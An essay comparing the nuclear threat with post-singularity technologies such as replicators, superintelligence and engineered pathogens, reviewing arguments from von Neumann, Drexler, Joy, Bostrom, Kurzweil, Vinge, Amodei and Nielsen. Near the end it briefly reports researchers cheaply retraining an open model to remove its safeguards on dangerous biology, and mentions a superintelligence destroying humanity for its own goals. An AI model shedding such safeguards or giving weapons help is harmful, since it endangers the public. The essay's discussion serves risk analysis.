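# Would Post-Singularity Technologies Dwarf the Nuclear Threat? Technological Capability and Civilisational Self-Destruction

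## The claim, its three meanings and the terms it uses

Many writers on technology hold that future advances which could end disease and scarcity could also destroy civilisation more thoroughly than a nuclear war. Much of this writing concerns the technological singularity, the point at which intelligence greater than human drives technological change faster than people can foresee or follow. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea, nevertheless came to think that nuclear war was more likely than these technologies to destroy civilisation, and that it was the thing most likely to prevent a singularity. Part of the disagreement is about words, since people mean at least three different things when they say that later technologies would "dwarf" the nuclear threat.

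The claim is easiest to understand by looking at the materials a weapon requires. A state that wants to fight a nuclear war needs rare isotopes of uranium or plutonium, large plants to produce them and, if the war is to threaten civilisation as a whole, a large arsenal. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a weapon that needs none of these, a replicator, which is a machine that builds copies of itself from surrounding materials. Nobody has built one, but Bostrom imagined a replicator the size of a bacterium that could feed on dirt or other organic matter. Thirty rounds of copying would turn one machine into about a billion, so one malicious person might be able to destroy the biosphere. Governments would find the technology hard to regulate because it requires no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories, a contrast with nuclear weapons that the engineer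 Eric Drexler had drawn in the 1980s. Bostrom warned that a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal, whereas a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can work even if a few people break it.

### The singularity and the technologies after it

The argument for a singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In a passage that Vinge (1993) later quoted at length, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention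 people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Yet he opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

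Vinge named the singularity, and his 1993 essay gave its usual definition, a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He explained it by comparison with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that a mind that ran these experiments faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge listed several routes to such a mind, including AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that fast progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches.

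Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If people could not automate the work of designing better hardware, performance would level off, bringing a golden age and an end of progress. Critics have since argued that each improvement in intelligence may be harder to find than the last. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By 2026 several leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, were saying that the singularity had already begun.

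"Post-singularity technologies" usually means four things: superintelligence, molecular manufacturing, designed organisms and self-expanding industry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Molecular manufacturing would build objects to atomic precision from a detailed design, feedstock and energy, and might produce replicators. Designed organisms include viruses altered to spread further or kill more. Bostrom illustrates the hazard with an accident in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox virus with 100% mortality, and 50% even among vaccinated mice. In self-expanding industry, robots and factories build more robots and factories, so output of every kind, including weapons, can grow by repeated doubling.

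The label "post-singularity" is loose, because people might build any of these technologies, except superintelligence, without a singularity. The mousepox researchers, for example, had no superintelligence to help them. A singularity would speed up the technologies' development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. On that view, several dangerous technologies might arrive almost together, with little time to build defences against one before the next appeared.

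### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The distinction follows Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as horrible but recoverable. The nuclear exchange might annihilate the cities it hit without ending humanity's prospects.

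An all-out war between the United States and Russia is harder to classify. Bostrom counted it as an existential risk without claiming that it would kill everyone. He considered an outcome a risk if people could not rule it out given what they knew, and in 2002 the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were poorly understood. Future arms races might also produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, since the world's plutonium stock was about two thousand tons, roughly ten times the amount in warheads. And if civilisation collapsed, the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although surviving records of how modern technology works would help them. Much of the case for treating nuclear war as an existential risk therefore depends on whether civilisation could recover, and nobody has direct experience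 of such a recovery.

The definition also affects the comparison because later technologies could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, for instance if a small group used the first superintelligence to permanently impose its values on the world. There are fewer ways a nuclear war could lead to the same result. Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent failure to advance, which he called technological arrest, so a world that gave up dangerous technology forever would not count as safe even if everyone lived in peace. Someone who cares only about extinction will rank the dangers differently.

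### Three meanings of "dwarfed"

The claim that later technologies would dwarf the nuclear threat can mean any of the following:

- **Damage:** a later technology could do more harm, in a single use or accident, than a nuclear war.
- **Share of risk:** later technologies account for more of the total probability of an existential catastrophe than nuclear weapons do.
- **Removal:** a later technology could abolish the nuclear threat or defend people against it.

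All three meanings appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper. His scenario of a replicator that consumes the biosphere is a claim about damage. He called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the 21st century, which is a claim about share of risk, though his tentative ranking of the causes of extinction put nuclear war below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and above badly programmed superintelligence. He also thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it would help reduce other risks, which is a claim about removal.

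An invented example shows that the claim can be true in one meaning and false in another. Suppose that over some century the chance of a nuclear war is 20%, and that one such war in ten would end civilisation for good. Nuclear weapons then contribute 2 percentage points of existential risk. Suppose also that there is a 0.5% chance that someone releases a designed virus that would kill everybody. The virus would dwarf nuclear war in damage, because any release would kill everybody, but nuclear war would contribute four times as much to existential risk.

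If the chance of a release rises to 10%, the virus contributes five times as much existential risk as nuclear war, so it dwarfs nuclear war in share of risk as well as in damage. This doesn't remove the nuclear threat, because the chance of a nuclear war is still 20%.

If the virus is instead back at 0.5% and engineers invent a harmless, reliable missile defence, the chance of a nuclear war might fall from 20% to 1%. Nuclear war would then contribute only 0.1 percentage points to the total, a fifth of what the virus does, although the virus is as dangerous as before. Later technologies can therefore come to dominate the total because the nuclear danger has shrunk, and a forecast in which they have the larger share does not by itself show that the world has become more dangerous.

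A later technology can also fail to remove the nuclear threat, or can make it worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could advise people on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, warn that destabilising advances in AI could rupture the balance of power and raise the odds of conflict between great powers. AI would then increase the nuclear threat before it did anything to remove it.

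### State risk, transition risk and the hazard rate

The risks from nuclear weapons and superintelligence also differ in how they relate to time. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A transition risk, or step risk, arises once, in passing to a new condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Without efforts at deflection, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Large nuclear arsenals also carry a state risk, because each further year they exist adds another chance for a war to start. Building the first superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk.

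Other things being equal, a state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon. A transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to delay, and the right pace depends on whether waiting would make the step safer. Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery concentrates a much larger risk into one day but offers many healthier years if it succeeds.

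Nuclear history contains both kinds of risk. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This transition risk ended within moments of the detonation, but the arsenals that followed created a lasting state risk. Superintelligence might also leave a lasting state risk if many rival groups came to control powerful AI systems. The surgical comparison fits best if a successful operation cures the disease.

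Whether state risk or transition risk is larger at present is a matter of judgement. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. It also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought the absence of visible alien civilisations gave some reason to doubt this.

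To compare the two kinds of risk, writers use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of technology and survival, apply it to existential catastrophe. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If δ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the probability of surviving to time t is

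S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds),

or, in words, e raised to minus the cumulative risk.

At a constant hazard rate of 0.2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cumulative risk over 100 years is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the probability of survival is e^−0.2, or about 82%. The chance of catastrophe is about 18% rather than 20% because a civilisation can perish only once. Over 1,000 years at the same rate, the probability of survival falls to about 14%.

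A hazard rate depends on which catastrophe it describes. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 0.2%, and one war in ten would end civilisation for good, the existential hazard rate is 0.02% a year, and the probability of getting through the century without an existential catastrophe is about 98%.

A transition risk can be added to the same sum. A single step with a 10% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.105 to the cumulative risk, as much as 53 years at 0.2%. The rate can also vary. *Stable and Unstable Risks*, an online essay, contrasts the likelihood of an existential nuclear war, which depends on geopolitical factors that are hard to predict, with the chance of an asteroid impact, which stays roughly the same from year to year. One very tense year with a hazard rate of 5% would add as much cumulative risk as 25 years at 0.2%.

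If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. Long-term survival therefore requires the rate to fall, as it does under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Stopping technological progress does not guarantee that fall. Nuclear weapons already exist, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation is not perfectly safe once a risky technology exists.

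The three meanings of "dwarfed" need different evidence. Conceptual argument and physical calculation are mostly relevant to damage. The historical and astronomical record and expert forecasts are mostly relevant to share of risk, and strategic analysis and war games are mostly relevant to removal. Formal models of the hazard rate are used to study whether faster progress makes survival more or less likely.

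## How singularity writers compared nuclear war with later technologies

The idea that nuclear weapons are an early stage of a growing danger is older than most writing about the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) set it out in *Can we survive technology?*, which he wrote for *Fortune* while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The article was part of "The Fabulous Future", a series for which the magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years of progress. The Free Press describes it as the exception in a cheerful series. Later writers kept much of his argument but changed his examples, and they disagreed about whether the newer dangers were already more urgent than nuclear weapons.

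### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

Von Neumann began by observing that the industrial revolution had given people cheaper energy, better control of machines and faster communications. They mostly used these gains to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits still set the pace of most activities. A faster ship, for example, enlarged the territory that a company or government could manage.

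For about 150 years this expansion was a safety factor. States could spread over more land and join into larger political units to relieve the tensions that new technology caused. But the Earth is finite, and von Neumann thought the limit to expansion was close. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and only Russia could suffer one without collapsing. Nuclear weapons completed this process, and he expected nations soon to be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

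John von Neumann saw the bomb as the latest product of a trend that would continue. "Present awful possibilities of nuclear warfare may give way to others even more awful," he wrote, and his main candidate was climate control. The eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 released a modest amount of energy, yet he estimated that its dust could have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit if it had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three. He also thought people could melt ice fields by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over them, for roughly what the railways had cost to build. In his view, a government that understood the climate well enough to improve it could also use it as a weapon.

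Climate warfare has not overtaken nuclear war as a threat, and the nearly free energy that von Neumann thought possible within a few decades has not arrived. These misses do not refute his general argument, since it applies to any technology whose effects reach across the planet, and he warned that most first guesses about the consequences of new technology are wrong. They do show that it is much easier to argue that something worse than the bomb is coming than to predict what it will be or when it will come.

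Von Neumann did not expect bans to help. He thought the sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, stopping one dangerous technology would mean stopping all technological progress. Officials had worked hard to keep secret military science apart from open science, and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, because any state that broke it would gain an advantage over the states that kept it. He argued that a world with an authority able to enforce such a ban would already have solved its international problems.

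He would have preferred governments to give up war, but he doubted that they would. The remaining remedy was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is uncomfortable because small chances of error accumulate, as with a hazard rate. If leaders face 1,000 dangerous decisions and get each one right 99.9% of the time, they have only about a 37% chance of getting them all right.

In his essay, von Neumann called it presumptuous to give a firm answer on whether war would come by 1980. Bostrom repeats a second-hand report that von Neumann was much gloomier than that, and had said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

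### The case that later weapons outdo the bomb

Drexler contrasted the materials needed for bombs and for replicators in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced many readers to molecular manufacturing. In its eleventh chapter, "Engines of Destruction", he argued that a single speck made of ordinary elements could destroy all life. Calculations are needed to determine whether such a speck is physically possible and how fast it could spread.

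Drexler warned that artificial organisms could outcompete living ones. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) later quoted a passage in which he imagined artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, which could still crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Either could do this without being designed as a weapon, if it were better than living things at gathering energy and materials.

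Drexler also pointed out that a bomb can only blast things, whereas replicators and AI systems could infiltrate a territory, seize it and govern it. A government that fires nuclear weapons at a country destroys much of what it might have wanted to rule. With machines to do the work of soldiers, police and labourers, it could take the country intact without needing the cooperation of its people. This difference affects how likely a technology is to be used, as well as how much damage it does, because governments have reasons to leave their nuclear weapons unused but would have many more occasions to use a technology that gave them lasting control.

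Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took the argument to a much wider audience in *Wired* magazine. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, above all because they could self-replicate. He wrote that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Like Drexler, he stressed that the newer technologies would need no rare materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons had also required information that governments protected, but Joy expected knowledge of the newer technologies to spread freely, so that individuals and small groups could cause disasters that previously only states could cause. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

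Joy thought the newer technologies would also be harder to control because companies were developing them for profit. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, military and civilian uses of nuclear technology were fairly easy to separate, and inspectors could detect the radioactivity from a test. Von Neumann had been less confident that useful techniques could be separated from harmful ones, in the nuclear field or any other. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which supports Joy on this point and gives reason to doubt that genetics or AI would be as easy to contain.

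Joy believed the world could end the threat of extinction from nuclear war by cutting the global stock to 100 weapons, whose combined destructive power would roughly equal that used in the Second World War. A technology that anyone with the right knowledge can reproduce cannot be limited in this way. His comparison of nuclear weapons with later technologies therefore rests partly on how hard each danger is to reverse.

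Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular manufacturing was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2026. His expectation that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 looks much more plausible. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies was too strong for biology, where a lack of practical laboratory skill is still an obstacle.

Bostrom's 2002 ranking gives less support than is often assumed to the view that later technologies are worse than nuclear war. Nuclear war stood second on his list of ways intelligent life might suddenly become extinct, behind only the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and he offered the order as a basis for discussion. Third was the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, followed by badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered disease and an accident with replicators. Someone who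 accepted the rest of the list but thought replicators impossible would have put nuclear war at the top.

Bostrom put nanotechnology first partly because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. Even if humanity survived the vulnerable period before the defence was ready, states with nanotechnology might still fight each other. Bostrom cited an argument by Mark Gubrud that molecular manufacturing would create stronger incentives than nuclear weapons did both to build up arms and to strike first in a crisis. Two evenly matched rivals might keep arming until a crisis set off a war. The worst case in this argument is a war between great powers, as it was for people who feared nuclear weapons.

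Bostrom also thought the order in which technologies arrived mattered. A superintelligence could speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the gap between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence, but getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He therefore favoured differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. By the time he wrote his book *Superintelligence*, he treated AI as the larger danger.

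### Giving up dangerous knowledge or building defences

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant ceasing to develop the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Officials had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that terrorists or hostile states could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

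That precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years, much as von Neumann's argument about the rewards for cheating would predict. The treaty also banned weapons but left biology free to advance, whereas Joy wanted limits on commercial research. He accepted that checking these limits would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, a strong code of ethics for scientists and some loss of privacy.

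His article began with a conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines. Kurzweil replied at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in a chapter on the intertwined promise and peril of the same three technologies. He agreed that the dangers were real but argued that abandoning the field would mean abandoning medical treatments too, because a laboratory that can design a treatment for a virus has much of the knowledge it would need to design a virus. He also argued that broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian level of control and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it while those trying to defend against them fell behind.

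Kurzweil accepted narrow limits, such as a rule against building replicators that could survive in the natural environment, but mainly proposed investing heavily in defences. He pointed to computer viruses, which copy themselves and which many people once expected to overwhelm computer networks. The networks survived because programmers built a kind of immune system that detected viruses and repaired the damage. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he applied the same position to advanced AI, where the defence is research on aligning AI systems' goals with human values.

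Joy had already given reasons to doubt the comparison with computer viruses. A computer virus can at worst disable machines or bring down a network, while a replicator could do damage in the physical world. Defences against computer viruses also improved through repeated attacks, but people can't learn that way if the first attack might kill them all.

Joy thought that the defences might be dangerous as well. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as the body's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a complete defence against ballistic missiles might be possible in a century or so, but said the technology would also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with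 missiles. If Clarke was right, removing the nuclear threat could leave people in greater danger.

Kurzweil's case against giving up whole fields of research is stronger than Joy's case for it, because Joy never explained how to stop a determined state from continuing in secret. Kurzweil's confidence in defence is harder to justify, because the same science produces both attack and defence, and the defence may not arrive first. Despite that confidence, Kurzweil put humanity's odds of survival at only "better than even", by Joy's account, and added that people had always accused him of optimism.

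### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge (2007) instead asked what would happen if the newer technologies never came. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given in San Francisco, he called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future. He was comparing it with other futures that people might survive and had set most catastrophes aside, so someone could agree with him and still believe that a catastrophe was more likely.

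Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which engineers never learned to write software that made full use of faster computers. Large automation projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would then want fewer advanced chips, manufacturers would slow their improvements, and the supporting research would stagnate. Strong AI would not arrive, and neither would technologies that depended on it, such as general-purpose nanotechnology.

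He thought this slower world might give people time to catch up with what they already knew, but that humanity's chances of surviving the century could become "more dubious". The weapons and the environmental threats would remain. He described 1970 to 1990 as a narrow passage in which states might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. People had since become distracted by nuclear terrorism, but he considered a return to mutual assured destruction (MAD) very plausible. In that standoff, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, and he thought that with environmental stress added, it could plausibly destroy civilisation.

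Vinge sketched three long-term futures by plotting technology against population:

- **A return to MADness:** the great powers rebuild their arsenals for mutual destruction, and civilisation collapses in what he called a "bad afternoon".
- **The golden age:** population falls peacefully, living standards become high everywhere, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years.
- **The wheel of time:** disasters, some of them caused by technology, repeatedly bring civilisation down, and the survivors rebuild it.

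He feared that the wheel of time was much more plausible than the golden age, but admitted that almost nothing was known about such cycles, except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth. He was sceptical of the early studies of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet, and of Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth*, which argued that nuclear war might end the human species. His concern did not depend on either, because he thought that MAD planning constantly raised the level of damage that planners considered acceptable. Even if the arsenals of the 1980s could not have ended civilisation, planners following the same logic might later build arsenals that could.

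Vinge hoped that self-sufficient settlements away from Earth would secure humanity's long-term survival. They would protect humanity against any disaster confined to one planet and, over time, create many separate histories from which people could learn. He acknowledged a short-term danger, since cheap access to space is close to being a weapon of mass destruction. An arms race might even be the most likely way to achieve that access.

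### Why Vinge ranked nuclear war first

Six years later, Vinge (2013) ranked the dangers in *MADness*, his response when the online magazine *Edge* asked a number of thinkers what people should be worried about. He wrote that war between great nations stood out because it was both likely in the next few decades and capable of destroying civilisation, especially if the countries involved followed a doctrine of mutually assured destruction (MAD). He thought many other dangers were likely but could not destroy civilisation by themselves, while some could destroy civilisation and even all life on Earth but seemed extremely unlikely in the near future.

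Vinge's most original argument starts from the same fear as Joy's. He divided people into Makers, who build things, and Breakers, who vandalise them. Makers far outnumber Breakers, but destruction is easier than construction, so a few Breakers could destroy civilisation if weapons of mass destruction became cheap enough. Vinge thought anyone frightened by this should be terrified of mutual assured destruction, under which the Makers do the Breakers' work. Hundreds of thousands of the most creative people in the most powerful societies, with enormous resources, try to ensure that nobody could survive a war.

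This is a good argument about how much destructive power a society can build, and it explains why a state's weapons are likely to be more formidable than a lone attacker's. It is less useful for judging how likely anyone is to use them. States that build nuclear arsenals also build locks, warning systems and chains of command, and their governments usually want to survive, whereas a lone attacker may not. Vinge conceded that a war of mutually assured destruction benefits no one, and that humanity survived the 20th century in large part because the United States and the Soviet Union were sincerely desperate to avoid one.

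Vinge instead based the probability in his ranking on how such wars might start. Political pressures could build over years, as they had before the First World War, with alliances drawing large powers into the quarrels of small ones. A war could also start very quickly, through automated systems that had to act faster than any person could respond. Von Neumann had assumed that human reaction times set a fixed pace for most activity, but Vinge saw that military automation had removed this limit, leaving people less time to correct a mistake. He thought humanity had survived the 20th century more by luck than by wisdom, and noted that this was the only test available.

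Vinge ranked MAD warfare first in "likelihood*destructiveness" only for as long as people could not defend themselves and lived within a volume smaller than the reach of their weapons, which he guessed might last decades. This condition closely resembles von Neumann's complaint that the Earth had become too small. Vinge's answer was to invent defences or spread into space, both of which require more technology. His ranking is therefore a reason to prevent war while progress continues. He ended by hoping that, if people avoided blowing themselves up, they would have time to create things whose benefits were beyond imagination, though he found even that a little worrying.

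Joy doubted that moving to other worlds would be enough to keep people safe, because they might take their dangers with them. His doubt applies more to some technologies than to others. Missiles built for a war on Earth would not reach a settlement in the asteroid belt, but a hostile superintelligence might.

### Where Vinge and Drexler disagree

Vinge's ranking is compatible with Drexler's argument about damage, because Drexler was describing what a replicator could do once somebody had built one. Vinge accepted that some unlikely dangers could end all life on Earth, which is more than he claimed for MAD. In 2007 he had also asked how close technology was to giving "irritable individuals the power to kill us all". He was unsure of the answer but plainly thought the question serious.

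Nuclear weapons and replicators differ mainly in probability and timing. Nuclear arsenals already exist, and leaders could use them today. Before a replicator could destroy anything, somebody would have to learn how to build one, release it or fail to prevent its release, and outpace any defence. Vinge multiplied the size of a disaster by its likelihood over the next few decades, and this difference in likelihood gives nuclear weapons much more weight. If replicators became practical while humanity was still confined to Earth and had no defence against them, the same reasoning could rank them above nuclear weapons.

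The ranking also depends on how one measures destructiveness. Suppose, for illustration, that over some decades there is a 10% chance of a MAD war that kills four billion of the world's eight billion people, and a 1% chance of a replicator release that kills everybody. Expected deaths are 400 million from the war and 80 million from the replicator, so the war ranks first by a factor of five. But if only one such war in fifty would lead to extinction, the chance of extinction through war is 0.2%, and the replicator ranks first by a factor of five. Vinge was concerned with the destruction of civilisation, while Bostrom's list of sudden disasters ranked causes of extinction. These different measures may explain part of the difference between their rankings, and Bostrom's longer horizon of a couple of centuries may explain another part.

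Vinge's argument about Makers would apply to any weapon that great powers built for mutual destruction. If two governments spent fortunes on replicators or engineered diseases, he could keep war between great powers at the top of his list even if nuclear weapons had become a minor part of such a war. Gubrud's argument about a nanotechnological arms race describes such a case. Vinge would then be right about who was most likely to use the most destructive weapon, even though Drexler was right about which weapon that was.

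### Amodei and technological adolescence

The best-known image in this debate is the astronomer Carl Sagan's "technological adolescence". In the film of his novel *Contact*, an astronomer who hopes to meet an alien civilisation says she would ask how it survived this stage without destroying itself. In a passage of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that Joy quoted, Sagan also described a "time of perils", in which planetary civilisations discover science and quickly gain the power to alter their worlds. Some limit what people may do and survive this period, while others perish. Sagan had also co-written the best-known early study of nuclear winter, one of the works that Vinge doubted.

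In January 2026 Dario Amodei applied the astronomer's question to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he was writing about a danger his own company was helping to create. He imagined the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species faces industrialisation and nuclear weapons and then, if it survives, learns to make machines that think. He called the last step the "hardest and final challenge".

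The sequence is a reasonable description of how the dangers arose, but it is misleading if it suggests that humanity has already got past the nuclear threat. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, so people will still be exposed to it while they build powerful AI. In his talk, Vinge supposed that software would fail and leave the world with its old dangers. But Amodei said AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, so the new danger is arriving while the old one remains.

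Amodei's most useful addition is an explanation of why the disasters that Joy predicted had not happened. Mass destruction requires ability and motive, and he suggested that few people have both. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline. Even a member of Aum Shinrikyo who was trained in virology tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult, which killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

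An example with invented figures shows how much this protection could matter. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause a plague and one in 100,000 has the ability. If the two traits are unrelated, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 with the motive and, on average, 0.08 with both. AI that could guide anyone through the work would raise that number towards 8,000, even if no more people wanted to cause a plague. This illustrates Amodei's fear that AI could break the link between training and destructive power.

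Amodei reported that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. These findings are more concrete than anything available to Joy. A very small chance is still small when doubled, and Amodei took seriously the objection that few disturbed people would have the patience for months of work. He did not expect an immediate wave of attacks, but he thought the risk was serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

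He was less hopeful than Kurzweil about defence. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a large scale. He thought that until technology changes that balance, the main protection would have to be safeguards that stop people from getting help with such weapons.

None of this shows that a biological attack would do far more damage than nuclear war. Amodei feared casualties "potentially in the millions or more", and a large nuclear war could kill far more people than that. He did describe one biological danger that might surpass nuclear war, which is mirror life. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, and in the worst case mirror life could crowd out all other life. Scientists are very uncertain whether anyone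 could create such organisms and what they would do.

Amodei worried substantially more about powerful states than about lone attackers, which put him closer to Vinge. A government with a large lead in AI might combine surveillance, propaganda and swarms of autonomous drones to conquer other countries or make its rule permanent. Drexler made much the same point in 1986 when he contrasted governing a territory with blasting it. Amodei added that nuclear weapons might fail to deter such a government, because its AI might locate missile submarines or might win control without giving its opponents a clear reason to fire.

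He admired Joy's essay but rejected its remedy. Like von Neumann, he thought stopping the technology was unworkable, because if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian governments would continue. He proposed denying those governments advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He most wanted to slow down China's government, which has nuclear weapons. If it believed it was about to lose a decisive contest, this effort to make AI safer could add to the great-power rivalry that Vinge feared most.

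## Why deeper knowledge may make civilisation easier to destroy

Drexler, Joy and Amodei each worried about particular technologies. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argued more generally that any deep enough understanding of the world can be used for harm as well as benefit. His worry would remain even if all of their examples turned out to be impossible. If he is right, the danger comes from knowledge itself and does not depend on an AI escaping human control.

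### How understanding serves harm

To treat a disease, researchers have to learn what makes it spread, how the body resists it and why some treatments have lethal side effects. Once they can change one of these things to make people healthier, they can often change it to make people sicker. Nielsen concluded that a better scientific model of biology makes both uses easier, because the model itself is neither good nor bad. He gave the example of quantum mechanics, which underlies semiconductors and much of molecular biology but also nuclear weapons. He found it hard to see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

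He admitted that the image of a dial that turns both ways fits nuclear weapons poorly, because a chain reaction is a sudden change in how matter behaves. He argued more broadly that deep knowledge comes before all its uses, so nobody can assume the good uses will outweigh the bad. He regarded that as an empirical question about the universe, and thought the benefits had mostly been worth the harm so far.

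Nielsen also worried about dangers that nobody has noticed. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would be inert. The case shows that outstanding scientists can overlook a deadly possibility in nature. It is weaker evidence that an unknown technology could end civilisation, since the designers were already trying to build an enormous bomb and underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half.

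Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns loss of control, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity while pursuing its own goals. Nielsen found this plausible but treated it as a special case of a broader risk. An AI that did exactly what its users asked could still speed up the discovery of weapons that are cheap, powerful and hard to defend against, and some user might then build one. He compared making a powerful AI system safe with making matches safe. People live with fire mainly because of safeguards outside the match itself, such as building materials, fire codes, alarms and fire services. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

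Nielsen expected safeguards inside AI systems to be fragile. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly released language model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology. Nielsen thought militaries and some companies would also find reasons to build models without safeguards. He argued that much research on making AI obedient adds to the danger, because it helps companies sell their systems and so speeds up discovery of every kind.

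The comparison with matches is too pessimistic for AI systems that a company runs on its own computers. Unlike matches, these systems can refuse requests and flag suspicious ones, and outsiders can't freely retrain them. Such safeguards could delay misuse, though perhaps only until openly released models become as capable.

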